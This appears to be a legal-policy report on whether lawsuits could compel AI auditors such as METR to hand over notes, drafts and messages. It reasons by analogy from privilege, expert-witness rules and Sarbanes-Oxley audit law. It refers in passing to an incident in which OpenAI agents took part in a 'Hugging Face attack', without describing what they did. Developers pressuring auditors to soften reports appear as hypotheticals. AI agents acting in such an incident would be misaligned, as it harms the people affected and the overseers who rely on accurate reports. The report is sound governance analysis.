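Clark Hill, a law firm that hackers had breached, had more careful paperwork. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Wengui v. Clark Hill* (2021), the firm pointed out that its outside litigation counsel had hired the investigators, Duff & Phelps. The firm also claimed to have run a separate investigation for business purposes with another company, eSentire. Judge James Boasberg read the Duff & Phelps report privately and, according to Business Law Today's *Wengui v. Clark Hill*, concluded that the firm would have prepared substantially the same document in the normal course of business. He did not accept that there had been two separate investigations. He also rejected attorney-client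 privilege because, as Wilson Sonsini's *Court Orders Production of a Data Breach Forensic Report* (2021) explains, the report was meant to provide security expertise rather than legal advice. It included recommendations for improving the firm's security, and the firm had given it to its IT staff and the FBI.

In the *Rutter's* case (2021), a judge ordered a Pennsylvania convenience-store chain to produce a report by Kroll, an investigation firm it had hired through outside counsel. Kroll's contract described the job as determining whether anyone had compromised sensitive data, and a company executive testified that he had not expected lawsuits at the time. The judge reasoned that a company that doesn't yet know whether a breach has happened cannot be preparing for a lawsuit over it.

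In 2015, the retailer Target won protection for the work of an investigation it had run under outside counsel, alongside a separate one for business reasons. Wilson Sonsini notes that a number of other courts have also protected reports commissioned by outside counsel. The companies that won could show that the report served a legal purpose and that separate work met their engineering needs.

OpenAI could not claim that METR's investigation happened because of a lawsuit. METR asked what the agents did and why, and OpenAI used the answers in its own report. If such investigations become routine, as METR wants, developers will find it even harder to make that claim about any one of them.

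### What happens to legal advice the auditor sees

Developers also worry that showing protected documents to an auditor could waive the protection. For attorney-client privilege, the worry is justified. The trial judge in *Textron* found that the company had waived the privilege by disclosing the contents of its spreadsheets to Ernst & Young, though he still protected them as work product.

Work-product protection is harder to lose. The other two documents in *Deloitte* were Dow's own: a memorandum by an accountant and an in-house lawyer, and an opinion by outside counsel. Dow gave them to Deloitte because Deloitte would not otherwise give Dow's accounts a clean audit opinion. Sentelle held that Dow had not waived protection, since Deloitte was neither an adversary in the tax dispute nor likely to pass the documents to one. Dow could reasonably expect secrecy because accountants' professional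 rules forbid them to disclose confidential client information without consent.

AI auditors have no equivalent professional code, so a developer would have to rely on its contract with the auditor. Sentelle explained that the promise of confidentiality must be fairly strong and unqualified. In earlier cases, his court had found it too weak to promise to keep material confidential "to the extent possible" or to give notice before releasing it. A clause requiring the auditor to warn the developer of a subpoena will therefore not preserve work-product protection by itself. The contract should also forbid the auditor to disclose the material. Anthropic avoids the problem by not giving METR legally privileged information.

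Government testers present a greater risk. In an earlier case, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave documents to the Defense Department's audit agency and lost protection for them against the IRS. Sentelle distinguished that case because the department was itself a potential adversary. A developer that hands legal analysis to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation might face the same argument if a federal agency later sued it.

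### Why accountants have no privilege

If no existing protection fits, AI auditors could ask a court to create one, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused to do so for accountants in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984).

The IRS was investigating the oil company Amerada Hess after finding $7,830 in questionable payments. It demanded the files of the company's auditor, Arthur Young, including working papers on how much more tax the company might owe. Such papers can contain interviews with employees and candid judgements on doubtful tax positions, and the Supreme Court acknowledged that they pinpoint a return's "soft spots". The appeals court had protected the papers because it feared that companies would otherwise hide information from their auditors.

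Chief Justice Warren Burger answered first that a lawyer is a loyal advocate for a client, but an independent auditor is a "public watchdog" who owes ultimate allegiance to creditors, shareholders and investors. Shielding the auditor's interpretations would ignore that public role, and might lead investors to see auditors as advocates for the companies. Second, he reasoned that companies would still be candid, because an auditor who met reluctance could refuse to give a clean opinion, and responsible managers would not risk that to hide a questionable tax position. Burger agreed that frankness with auditors is in the public interest, but he left Congress to balance the competing interests. He added that the Securities and Exchange Commission or a private plaintiff suing over securities would surely be entitled to the same papers.

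*Arthur Young* concerned an IRS summons, which has an unusually broad statutory basis, so it doesn't settle whether a party to a private lawsuit could obtain an AI auditor's notes and drafts. Its reasoning still applies uncomfortably well, because the more an AI auditor presents itself as the public's representative inside a developer, the more it resembles the watchdog Burger described. Only his answer on candour applies poorly, because a public company must have its accounts audited and suffers if the auditor won't approve them, while most AI developers can decline to invite an auditor back. Even so, in August METR's warnings about incomplete data did persuade OpenAI to provide more.

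Federal Rule of Evidence 501 lets judges recognise new privileges "in the light of reason and experience", but they seldom do. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court recognised one for psychotherapists. It reasoned that therapy depends on trust and that patients would say less without a privilege, so courts would gain little evidence by refusing one. Every state already had some version of the privilege. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Court refused to protect confidential reviews of professors seeking tenure. It doubted that disclosure would make reviewers much less frank, and it noted that Congress had not created such a privilege.

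AI auditors look more like the tenure reviewers. No fifty-state consensus supports a privilege for them, and the evidence that disclosure would silence developers' staff is thin. Rule 501 also requires federal judges to apply state privilege law when state law governs the claim, as it does in most injury suits. California's Evidence Code leaves new privileges to the legislature, so a judge applying its law could not create one for auditors even if the arguments for it were good.

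Some developers might instead invoke a "self-critical analysis" privilege, meant to let organisations examine their own failures frankly. A federal trial judge in Washington used similar reasoning in 1970 to protect the minutes of hospital staff meetings, but the idea has fared poorly since. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, let an injured sailor obtain the minutes of a ship's safety committee. It reasoned that companies already have strong reasons to review their own safety, such as avoiding accidents and lawsuits, and rarely stop because an opponent might read the results. Eight years later the same court declined to recognise the privilege at all. An AI developer would find it even harder to claim the privilege for a third-party audit, because the criticism came from outside the company.

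### The professors' tapes

Scholars have had more success than accountants in protecting their notes. In 1998 Microsoft was defending itself against the government's antitrust case, which accused it of using its power over operating systems to crush Netscape, a rival maker of web browsers. Michael Cusumano of MIT and David Yoffie of Harvard had written a book about the two companies, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former Netscape employees. Some of these employees had described Netscape's mistakes, which Microsoft wanted to prove, so it subpoenaed the professors' notes, tapes and transcripts.

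Judge Selya (1998), in *In Re: Cusumano v. Microsoft*, upheld a refusal to order academic researchers to hand over such material. The First Circuit already gave journalists some protection, and Selya extended it to academics who gather information to publish it, because sources who feared a subpoena would stop talking to either group. The protection is partial and depends on a balancing test. The party that wants the material must show that its claim of need is not frivolous, the researcher must then justify withholding it, and the judge weighs the need against the harm to the flow of information.

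Microsoft's need was real, but it had the manuscript in time, the quotations named their speakers, and its lawyers could have questioned the speakers directly. Judge Selya weighed that need against the harm to future research and the professors' status as outsiders to the case, and he gave special weight to their outsider status. He also upheld the trial judge's offer to review particular notes in private if a quotation in the book conflicted with other evidence.

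The professors' arrangements look much like an AI auditor's. Their non-disclosure agreement with Netscape allowed disclosure under a court order, after notice to the company. A Netscape official sat in on the interviews, and Netscape's managers previewed planned quotations. Microsoft argued that the interviews were therefore not truly confidential. Selya accepted that confidentiality comes in degrees and found the interviews confidential enough to merit protection.

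METR could make a similar case. It takes no payment, intends to publish, and depends on employees being willing to talk. *Cusumano* would not bind a judge in California, but Selya cited a Ninth Circuit decision, *Shoen v. Shoen*, that protects an investigative author's material even when it is not confidential. A plaintiff suing OpenAI could also question the nine researchers under oath, as Microsoft could have questioned Netscape's staff.

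The professors' service to the public was a reason to protect their papers, but in *Arthur Young* the accountants' duty to the public was a reason to open theirs. I think the best way to reconcile the two cases is to look at power.

Securities law requires companies to hire accountants, and an accountant can refuse a clean opinion to a company that withholds information, whereas the professors could only ask for it. An unpaid auditor working by invitation is in the professors' position, but one that carries out audits required by law would be closer to the accountants, and courts might be more willing to order it to hand over its files.

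METR's argument has weak points. Its report covers the events at issue in the imagined lawsuit, so METR is more closely connected to the case than the professors were. Some of its material, such as the record of how its drafts changed, may not be available from any witness. The argument would be weaker still for an auditor that works mainly for the developer. The decisions Selya relied on protect people who intended from the start to inform the public. A private report isn't meant to do that, and neither is most of what Goodfire will tell OpenAI's researchers.

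Boston College had promised strict confidentiality to people interviewed about the conflict in Northern Ireland. When British authorities wanted the recordings for a criminal investigation into a death, a trial judge ordered the college to hand over 85 interviews. The First Circuit's *United States v. Trs. of Boston College* (2013) narrowed the order but did not cancel it. In a related case, the same court held that two of the project's researchers had no constitutional basis for challenging the subpoenas, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court rejects academic researchers' reporter's privilege*.

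### Limiting the damage

If a judge orders production, OpenAI could ask for a protective order under Rule 26(c), which most judges would consider enough to protect a trade secret such as its training methods. But judges can modify the order later, other litigants and journalists can ask for access, and material used at trial usually becomes public.

A protective order also helps the developer more than the auditor. Developers mainly fear that their secrets will reach rivals, but auditors fear that employees will stop talking to them. An engineer may not be much reassured that only the plaintiff's lawyers will read his remarks. In *Cusumano*, the professors won even though Microsoft pointed out that a protective order already covered Netscape's proprietary information and that Netscape had not opposed disclosure.

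Federal Rule of Evidence 502 covers waiver of attorney-client privilege and work product. Its most useful provision lets a federal judge order that disclosure during a case waives nothing, and the order then binds other federal and state courts. The parties can therefore exchange many documents without fearing that one email disclosed by mistake will waive their protection in every court.

Rule 502 cannot protect material that had no protection to begin with, which includes most audit notes. It also does not cover what a developer shows an auditor outside a lawsuit. Its provision on accidental disclosure applies only to disclosures made in federal proceedings or to federal agencies. If an auditor working inside OpenAI came across a lawyer's email by mistake, a judge would have to decide under ordinary case law whether OpenAI had waived privilege.

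### Prompts as evidence

Auditors now do much of their reading with AI models, and every prompt and answer may leave a record. In February 2026, two federal courts ruled differently on whether an opposing party can obtain such records.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a man under criminal investigation asked the public version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about his situation and later gave the answers to his lawyers. Mukhi, Kolodner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* that Judge Jed Rakoff protected none of this material because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to third parties, and the defendant had acted without his lawyers' direction. Rakoff suggested, in reasoning close to that of *Kovel*, that the result might have been different if the lawyers had told him to use Claude, since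 it might then have worked like a lawyer's expert assistant.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman suing her former employer without a lawyer used ChatGPT to research the law and draft her filings. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti ruled that her prompts were protected as work product. Disclosure waives that protection only if it is made to an adversary or is likely to reach one, and he regarded ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person. A magistrate judge in Colorado reached a similar conclusion in March on similar facts, according to the New York City Bar Association's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege*.

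The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because Warner was representing herself and preparing her own case, while Heppner's lawyers conceded that the documents did not reflect their strategy. Covington's blog Inside Class Actions describes two California decisions that fit the same pattern, in which courts treated prompts that lawyers wrote for a case as work product.

An auditor gains little from this because it is neither a litigant nor a litigant's lawyer. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' transcripts, and its prompts for this are working notes. A court that could order METR to produce handwritten notes could order it to produce the prompts too. The prompts may also be easier to find, because METR ran them on a model made by OpenAI, the company it was auditing, and OpenAI may have logs of them, depending on the terms METR used.

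The New York City Bar Association argues that courts should focus on these logs rather than on anything a model absorbs in training. Some providers offer business customers a setting that discards prompts immediately. An auditor could insist on that setting, but a court can order a provider to keep existing logs that its policy would otherwise delete, as one did in May 2025 in the copyright litigation against OpenAI.

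### Has anyone tried?

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone has subpoenaed an AI auditor, because lawyers serve subpoenas directly on the recipient and the court's public file usually shows one only if the two sides dispute it. While President Biden's 2023 order on AI was still in force, Eichen and colleagues wrote that no court had directly ruled on privilege for red-teaming.

In 2025 OpenAI, then defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised its plans to restructure, including the AI safety advocacy group Encode. METR's file would be a more obvious target in California's lawsuit, because the state relies partly on the Hugging Face incident and METR wrote the most detailed outside account of it. If that case is in a state court, state discovery rules would replace Rule 45, but METR would have much the same choice of objections.

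## How do the rules for expert witnesses treat drafts, notes and communications?

An expert witness works much like an AI auditor. The expert studies evidence supplied mostly by one side, writes drafts, discusses the work with that side's lawyers, and signs an opinion that the other side must be able to test. Since 2010, the federal rules have protected experts' drafts and most of their messages with lawyers, but not their notes. A legislature could copy these rules to protect AI auditors, but they would shield less than an auditor or developer might expect.

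### What an expert must reveal

A testifying expert will give evidence at trial, while a consulting expert only advises the party that hired him. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(a)(2)(B), a testifying expert whom a party has hired for the case must normally sign a written report containing:

1. every opinion the expert will give, with the basis and reasons for it
2. the facts or data the expert considered in forming those opinions
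3. any exhibits the expert will use to summarise or support them
4. the expert's qualifications, including publications from the past ten years
5. a list of cases in which the expert testified in the past four years
6. the expert's pay for the study and testimony.

The second item requires an expert to disclose facts they considered, even if they did not rely on them, as Judge Consuelo Callahan explained in the Ninth Circuit's *Republic of Ecuador v. Mackay* (2014). An expert who has considered an unfavorable dataset therefore cannot keep it out of the report by deciding not to use it.

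METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack would satisfy much of this list. It gives METR's conclusions and reasons, and it discloses what METR received from OpenAI. It does not include all the facts METR considered, because OpenAI limited the excerpts METR could publish. If METR had been a party's hired expert, the opposing side could have obtained all the transcripts METR considered, perhaps under a protective order. But METR's timeline revealed more about drafts than the rule requires, since an expert's report need not mention them.

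### Why the drafters changed the rule in 2010

The Advisory Committee, a group of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts the civil rules, first opened testifying experts to discovery in 1970. It reasoned that a lawyer cannot cross-examine an expert effectively without preparation, or rebut testimony without knowing it in advance. In 1993 the committee began requiring a written report containing the "data or other information" the expert had considered. Most courts took this to mean everything a lawyer gave a testifying expert, including the lawyer's own theories about the case. Some also ordered experts to produce drafts of their reports.

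The committee described the results in its notes to the 2010 amendments. Costs had risen, and some lawyers hired two sets of experts so that they could speak freely to one and have the other testify. Others became guarded with their testifying experts, and the experts adopted habits that protected them from discovery but interfered with their work. Corporate Counsel's *Amended Rule 26 No More Expert Games* (2011) gives a lawyer's account of these habits. Careful lawyers wrote to their experts as little as possible and avoided multiple drafts. Their opponents spent hours of depositions asking about conversations with the expert, hoping to learn the other side's strategy or show that a lawyer had influenced the opinion. Practical Law's *Expert Q&A on the Rule 26 Amendments* (2014) also describes "elaborate tactics to avoid creating a discoverable record".

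This is better evidence for the candour argument than anything yet available about AI audits, because it describes what people did when they expected an opponent to read their drafts. But the committee relied on what it had "been told repeatedly" rather than on measurements, and lawyers stood to gain from the change. Discovery of experts' files was also routine, so everyone involved planned for it, whereas no subpoena to an AI auditor is publicly known. The habits concerned what lawyers and experts wrote down, so they are weak evidence about whether an engineer would refuse to tell an auditor something.

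A legal academic who had mostly researched the cross-examination of experts wrote to the committee to oppose the proposed protection for drafts and lawyers' communications (*Proposed amendments to Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*).

The drafters replaced "data or other information" with "facts or data", so that an expert would no longer have to disclose a lawyer's theories. They then added two protections. Rule 26(b)(4)(B) covers drafts of an expert's report, in whatever form the expert records them. Rule 26(b)(4)(C) covers communications between a party's attorney and an expert who must write a report, except for the parts that:

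- relate to the expert's pay
- identify facts or data that the attorney provided and the expert considered
- identify assumptions that the attorney provided and the expert relied on.

The committee interpreted the exception for pay broadly to include other benefits, such as a promise of more work if the party wins, because an opponent should be able to look for sources of bias. The exception for facts is narrower. If a lawyer emails an expert a laboratory result, the opponent can learn the result and that the lawyer supplied it, but not the lawyer's discussion of why it might matter.

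An opponent can still obtain a protected draft by meeting the usual test of need for work product, but the committee expected this to be rare because the opponent can learn a lot about the opinion in other ways.

Consulting experts have stronger protection. Under Rule 26(b)(4)(D), an opponent ordinarily cannot discover what a consulting expert knows or thinks. The main exception is for "exceptional circumstances" that make it impracticable to get the information elsewhere, such as when the consultant inspected something that no longer exists. For example, OpenAI said it had deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face attack. If a consultant had tested that model before then, a plaintiff would have a good argument for seeing the results.

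The 2010 provisions remain in force. The latest changes to Rule 26, which the Supreme Court (2025) sent to Congress, concern only how the parties plan to handle claims of privilege.

### The notes of Chevron's experts

In 2011 a court in Lago Agrio, Ecuador, ordered Chevron to pay about $18.2 billion for pollution that the plaintiffs blamed on Texaco, an oil company Chevron had since acquired. Ecuador's highest court later halved the award. Chevron had begun an international arbitration against the Republic of Ecuador, and both sides asked US courts for evidence to use in it. The Republic wanted the files of several of Chevron's experts, arguing that the files would show that Chevron and its experts had sampled selectively to get favourable results.

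Chevron's lawyers argued that, after the 2010 amendments, the general protection for work product covered everything a testifying expert wrote or received. That protection, Rule 26(b)(3), applies to material prepared "by or for" a party or its representative, and the lawyers read the new protections for drafts and lawyers' messages as examples of it. Three federal appeals courts rejected this argument within three months.

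Robert Hinchee, an environmental engineer in Florida, produced about 94,000 pages with Chevron but withheld 1,200 documents. The trial judge read 40 of them in private and protected one, a draft of an expert report. The other 39 were Hinchee's notes to himself and his emails with non-lawyers, including fellow experts and Chevron employees. One of those employees was Sara McMillen, a scientist who managed the technical team for the Ecuadorian lawsuit.

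Judge Frank Hull upheld the order in the Eleventh Circuit's *Republic of Ecuador v. Hinchee* (2013). She reasoned that the drafters could easily have protected experts' notes and their messages with non-lawyers in 2010, so the omission looked deliberate. It also made sense, she explained, because a testifying expert is supposed to give an independent opinion, and the other side must be able to ask how and why he formed it. Chevron could remove only a lawyer's own opinions from the documents.

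The other two courts reached the same result but emphasized different points. In the Tenth Circuit's *In re Application of the Republic of Ecuador* (2013), Judge Paul Kelly pointed out that the representatives listed in Rule 26(b)(3), such as attorneys and insurers, act on a party's behalf, and nobody had shown that Chevron's expert, the ecologist Bjorn Bjorkman, could do so. Callahan was more willing to concede that the wording gave Chevron some support. The First Circuit had protected a medical expert's letter on similar grounds in 1982. But she concluded from the rule's history that the drafters had wanted to protect lawyers' thinking without limiting an opponent's ability to understand the expert's analysis.

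In a footnote, she added that a party that shows ordinary work product (material that does not reveal a lawyer's thinking) to a testifying expert usually waives protection for it. Dow, by contrast, kept its protection in *Deloitte* after showing documents to its financial auditor. A law that treated AI auditors as testifying experts could therefore leave developers with less protection for what they share than they have now.

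Notes are not always easy to tell from drafts. The trial court in one of the California cases protected draft worksheets along with draft reports. *Rule 26 Amendments* (Mainland, 2021) describes a ruling in the Ecuador litigation that opened an expert's notes, task lists, outlines and memoranda to discovery. An expert may therefore be able to keep an idea private if it is written in a draft report, but the same idea in a notebook is open to discovery. The distinction would matter for METR, whose first draft left OpenAI in the same batch as some of its notes.

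Litigants can avoid these disputes by agreeing not to seek either side's expert notes. Law360's *9th Circ. Clarifies Scope Of Rule 26 Expert Discovery* (2014) reports that parties often settle the scope of expert discovery in advance. An auditor and developer cannot do the same, because the person who later wants the notes is not part of their agreement.

### Instructions in England, and experts chosen by a court

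In English courts, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay the expert, as ACCA's *Ministry of Justice civil procedure rules Part 35* (2023) summarises. Rule 35.10 of *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* requires an expert's report to state the substance of all material instructions, written or oral, on which it was based.

The rule also removes privilege from those instructions, but a judge will not order a party to disclose a specific document containing them, or let the other side question the expert about them, unless there are reasonable grounds to think the expert's statement of the instructions is inaccurate or incomplete. Under the Ministry of Justice's practice direction, the judge then allows cross-examination if it appears to be in the interests of justice. The New Law Journal (2024) warns that people often misunderstand when a party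 has waived privilege over an expert's instructions. An expert's earlier drafts generally remain privileged, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Jackson v Marley Davenport* (2004). The family courts' rule, in *Part 25 Experts and Assessors* (2014), simply provides that instructions to the expert are not privileged.

The US rule requires disclosure of the facts and assumptions a lawyer gave the expert, but not necessarily of what the lawyer asked the expert to do. The English rule requires the expert to report the request. In METR's case, the request would include the agreed questions and the dates OpenAI chose. METR published both only because OpenAI had agreed to let it, but a rule like England's would have required METR to publish them.

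An English-style rule would also give outsiders some way to check statements such as METR's certificate about OpenAI's redactions. A judge applying a version of Rule 35.10 to redactions could leave the underlying messages private unless there was good reason to doubt the certificate.

Courts can also choose an expert themselves. In England, the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35* lets a judge direct the parties to use a single joint expert. In the US, Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets a judge appoint an expert after hearing from the parties. The expert must tell all the parties about any findings, and each party may depose and cross-examine the expert. The judge sets the expert's pay, which the parties share in most civil cases. A court-appointed expert is closer than a hired one to what people want from an independent auditor, and the shared pay resembles Siegel-Singh's proposal for a common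 fund. Rule 706 has no provision protecting the expert's drafts or notes.

A court-appointed expert is not necessarily independent, as the Ecuadorian lawsuit showed. The Lago Agrio court had ordered an independent expert to assess the damage. In March 2014, Judge Lewis Kaplan of the federal court in Manhattan found that consultants for the plaintiffs had secretly written most of that expert's report. The report alone would not have revealed this, but some of the evidence came from the consultants' own files, which Chevron had obtained with the same kind of US court order that the Republic later used against Chevron's experts.

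### How closely does an auditor resemble an expert?

Everyone in the courtroom knows that a testifying expert was hired to support one party's case, and the jury can take the expert's pay and past testimony into account. An AI auditor's relationship to the company is less clear. METR and Transluce are unpaid, but they can't start work unless OpenAI gives them access. Readers who trust an auditor because it is independent have more reason than a jury to want to know how the company influenced the report.

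There is also usually no lawyer between the auditor and the company. In a lawsuit, a lawyer typically chooses the expert, frames the questions and sends the evidence, and the 2010 amendments were meant to keep that lawyer's strategy private. The idea goes back to *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), in which the Supreme Court reasoned that lawyers would leave much of their thinking unwritten if opponents could demand it. The nine people METR spoke to in depth at OpenAI were researchers, and their explanations of how the agents behaved were evidence about the incident rather than plans for a trial.

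The biggest difference between expert witnesses and AI auditors is cross-examination. Courts can keep an expert's drafts private because the opponent has the report and the facts behind it, can question the expert under oath before and during the trial, and can hire another expert to disagree. Readers of METR's report can't do any of this without a lawsuit. Another auditor could repeat the work, but only with OpenAI's permission and data. A rule that kept auditors' drafts private without offering the other checks would copy only the part of the compromise that protects the expert.

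Audits also differ from expert testimony in who relies on them. A jury uses an expert's opinion to decide one case, after hearing the other side's criticism of it. Regulators, customers and insurers may rely on an audit for as long as the model is in use, and most of them will never hear from anyone with both the information and the motive to challenge the audit. In this respect, auditors are more like the accountants in *Arthur Young* than like expert witnesses.

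The timing of an audit is also a problem, because the expert rules are for people who learn about a dispute through preparing for trial. The committee explained in 1970 that an expert who was "an actor or viewer" in the events should be treated as an ordinary witness, a passage that Hull quoted in a footnote. An embedded evaluator who watched an incident unfold would fit that description. METR's researchers arrived at OpenAI after the attack, but they were not preparing for trial either.

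The consulting expert is a better match for some of the work. Goodfire, for example, does something like a consultant's job for OpenAI, but the protection for consulting experts would apply only if OpenAI had hired it because of litigation. The protection also makes sense only while the developer doesn't use the consultant's opinion to support its case. If a developer publicised a consultant's favourable findings, it would be asking people to rely on an opinion they could not test.

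### Which messages would stay private?

A law copied word for word from Rule 26(b)(4) would protect almost none of METR's records, because Rule 26(a)(2) did not require METR's report. A more useful law would apply the same wording to audits, with the developer as the "party" and its lawyers as the "party's attorney". A law more generous to developers would replace "attorney" with "developer", so that messages from any of the company's staff received the same protection.

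The table applies both versions to hypothetical examples of messages and records that an investigation like METR's could produce. "Open" means that an opponent in a lawsuit could normally obtain the item.

| Item | Rule protects the developer's lawyers | Rule protects the whole developer |
|---|---|---|
| A company lawyer comments on how a draft describes the company's legal duties | Private | Private |
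| A researcher sends the exact times of some of the agents' actions | Open | Open, as facts supplied |
| A researcher argues that missing transcripts do not affect the conclusions | Open | Private |
| A manager asks the auditor to soften a paragraph | Open | Private |
| A researcher tells the auditor to assume a dataset is complete, and the auditor does | Open | Open, as an assumption relied on |
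| The same request, but the auditor refuses | Open | Private |
| The company offers free credits, or hints at future access in return for a gentler report | Open | Open, as pay or another benefit |
| The auditor's drafts | Private | Private |
| The auditor's test logs and analyses | Open | Open |
| The auditor's notes of an interview with an engineer | Open | Facts open, the rest disputed |

Either version could lead to arguments about whether a draft that a researcher has marked up is protected. Both versions protect drafts, but a marked-up draft is also a message from someone who is not a lawyer, and only the second version protects those messages. OpenAI gave METR four rounds of comments in August, so a court could not treat this as minor.

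The first version would give OpenAI a reason to send everything through its legal department. The committee thought the protection for a party's attorney would often extend to in-house lawyers, so a manager's complaint about tone could become private if a company lawyer made it. Developers might also discourage researchers from writing to auditors, or from talking to them without a lawyer present. METR learned a lot from direct conversations with researchers, and making those conversations risky could do more damage than an occasional subpoena.

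The second version avoids that problem, and there is a reasonable argument for it. A developer's researchers supply an auditor with evidence, explain it and comment on drafts, much as lawyers do for an expert. If lawyers and experts stopped writing things down because opponents could read them, researchers and auditors might do the same, and the auditor would lose useful corrections.

But the second version would hide the messages that would best show whether a company had softened a report. It would even hide failed attempts to soften one, since the exception for assumptions covers only assumptions the expert relied on. The exception for facts wouldn't always help either. An engineer who told an auditor that a monitoring system had failed on a particular night would be supplying a fact, but if she said that her managers did not take monitoring seriously, the company's lawyers could call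 that an opinion and try to keep it private.

It would also reverse the result in *Hinchee*. McMillen knew the science, worked for the company and managed its technical team for the lawsuit, much as a senior researcher might manage a developer's side of an audit. Her emails to the expert had to be disclosed because she was not a lawyer and they did not contain a lawyer's thinking. Protecting a researcher's emails to an AI auditor would need a different justification, and the only one offered so far is the argument about candour.

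## How do other industries treat auditors' and investigators' records?

Lawmakers have had to decide how much weight to give the argument about candour in other industries. Financial auditors, air-crash investigators, hospitals and food auditors all depend on people who may prefer to say little, and a US statute covers each group's records. The statutes differ on who may read the working notes, how long they must be kept, what must be reported, and what plaintiffs can use in court.

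### Financial auditors must keep a full file

As the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, destroyed large numbers of documents related to the company. The next year, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers the firms that audit public companies, writes their standards, inspects their work and disciplines them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anyone who knowingly and wilfully destroys audit records that the law requires a firm to keep now faces up to ten years in prison.

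The Sarbanes-Oxley Act directs the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to make auditors keep enough documentation to support their conclusions for at least seven years, as the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3* explains. Under the current standard, *AS 1215*, the working papers must allow an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand what the team did, what it found and who did the work. They must also include information that contradicts the final conclusions on significant matters, and a record of how the team settled its disagreements. A team member who still disagrees with the final conclusions should document the disagreement.

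The firm must assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing its report. After that it may add material if it records the date, the author and the reason, but it may not delete anything. The deadline used to be 45 days, according to the SEC, and Bramwell reports in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that the shorter period leaves less opportunity for improper changes. In 2019, for example, KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges that included altering old working papers after obtaining stolen information about which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect.

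These rules encourage auditors to keep full records even if they fear a subpoena. Under Section 5097 of the California Business and Professions Code, a gap in the file creates a presumption that the auditor did not do the undocumented work, which the auditor must then rebut. The PCAOB also doesn't accept an oral explanation alone as proof that the auditor did the work.

A financial auditor's drafts get less protection than an expert witness's. The SEC's retention rule covers emails that contain conclusions, opinions or analyses. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2003, it explained that firms generally need not keep superseded drafts or notes of preliminary thinking, unless they contain information on a significant matter that is inconsistent with the final conclusions. Because *Arthur Young* left accountants without a federal privilege, a plaintiff can subpoena whatever records they keep.

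### The regulator's criticisms stay private

The PCAOB can demand working papers and testimony from an audit firm, and can revoke the registration of one that refuses. But under Section 105 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, documents that the PCAOB prepares or receives in an inspection or investigation, or that others prepare specifically for it, are confidential and privileged, so litigants cannot obtain them. The PCAOB can share them with the SEC and certain other authorities without losing the privilege.

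Congress created the Sarbanes-Oxley privilege for PCAOB materials with the previous overseer of auditors in mind. That overseer had blamed part of its ineffectiveness on its inability to keep its files from people suing accounting firms, according to Morris (2015) in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Privilege for PCAOB Materials*. The Center for Audit Quality (2009), which represents audit firms, argues that confidentiality makes a "constructive dialogue" with inspectors possible. It has an obvious interest in confidentiality, but the earlier overseer's complaint supports its argument.

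Two court decisions show that the privilege protects an auditor's communications with PCAOB inspectors but not its ordinary audit work. In a securities fraud case that Hamilton (2010) describes, a federal judge ruled that the privilege protects only what an audit firm prepared specifically for the PCAOB, and ordered the auditor to hand over its other documents on the disputed transactions. In *Bennett v. Sprint Nextel Corporation* (2012), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, plaintiffs wanted documents from a PCAOB inspection of KPMG, Sprint Nextel's auditor. The judge refused, and the protected material included direct communications between the inspectors and KPMG, according to WilmerHale's *Court Considers Sarbanes-Oxley Act Privilege for PCAOB Inspections*.

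This secrecy has drawbacks. The PCAOB publishes a report on each firm it inspects, but does not name the companies whose audits it found defective, as Compliance Week notes. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months, which gives firms a reason to fix them but means investors never learn about them. Disciplinary hearings are private unless the PCAOB finds good cause to open them and the parties consent. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, has said that firms "slow roll" these cases so that nothing becomes public for years (National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026)).

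Some evidence suggests that inspections improve audits. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics* compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies. The PCAOB could inspect some of them, while other governments kept its inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. But every inspection was confidential, so the study doesn't show whether confidentiality helped.

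### Pressure on the auditor

Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids a company's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, to fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate or mislead an auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. The SEC's rule also covers people who should have known that their pressure could have that result. Its examples of improper influence include offering future contracts, threatening to cancel existing ones, and trying to have a partner removed from the audit. Only the SEC can enforce the ban in civil cases. AI evaluators asked for something similar, protection from retaliation, in an open letter in September 2026.

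Other rules help prevent executives from pressuring the auditor. Independent directors on the company's audit committee, rather than its executives, hire, pay and oversee the auditor. The auditor must send them its material written communications with management, including any list of errors that management declined to correct. In an AI audit, the comparable step would be to give independent directors the developer's comments on each draft.

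A listed company must make public disclosures when its auditor resigns or is dismissed, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003). These include any disagreements over the scope of the audit, and any case in which the auditor said the scope needed to grow significantly and it did not. METR's pilot had no such requirement, and a developer could withdraw without any public trace.

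### Section 10A: from management to the SEC

Financial auditors normally keep their clients' information confidential. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, sets out when they must go over the client's head. The U.S. Code lays down these steps:

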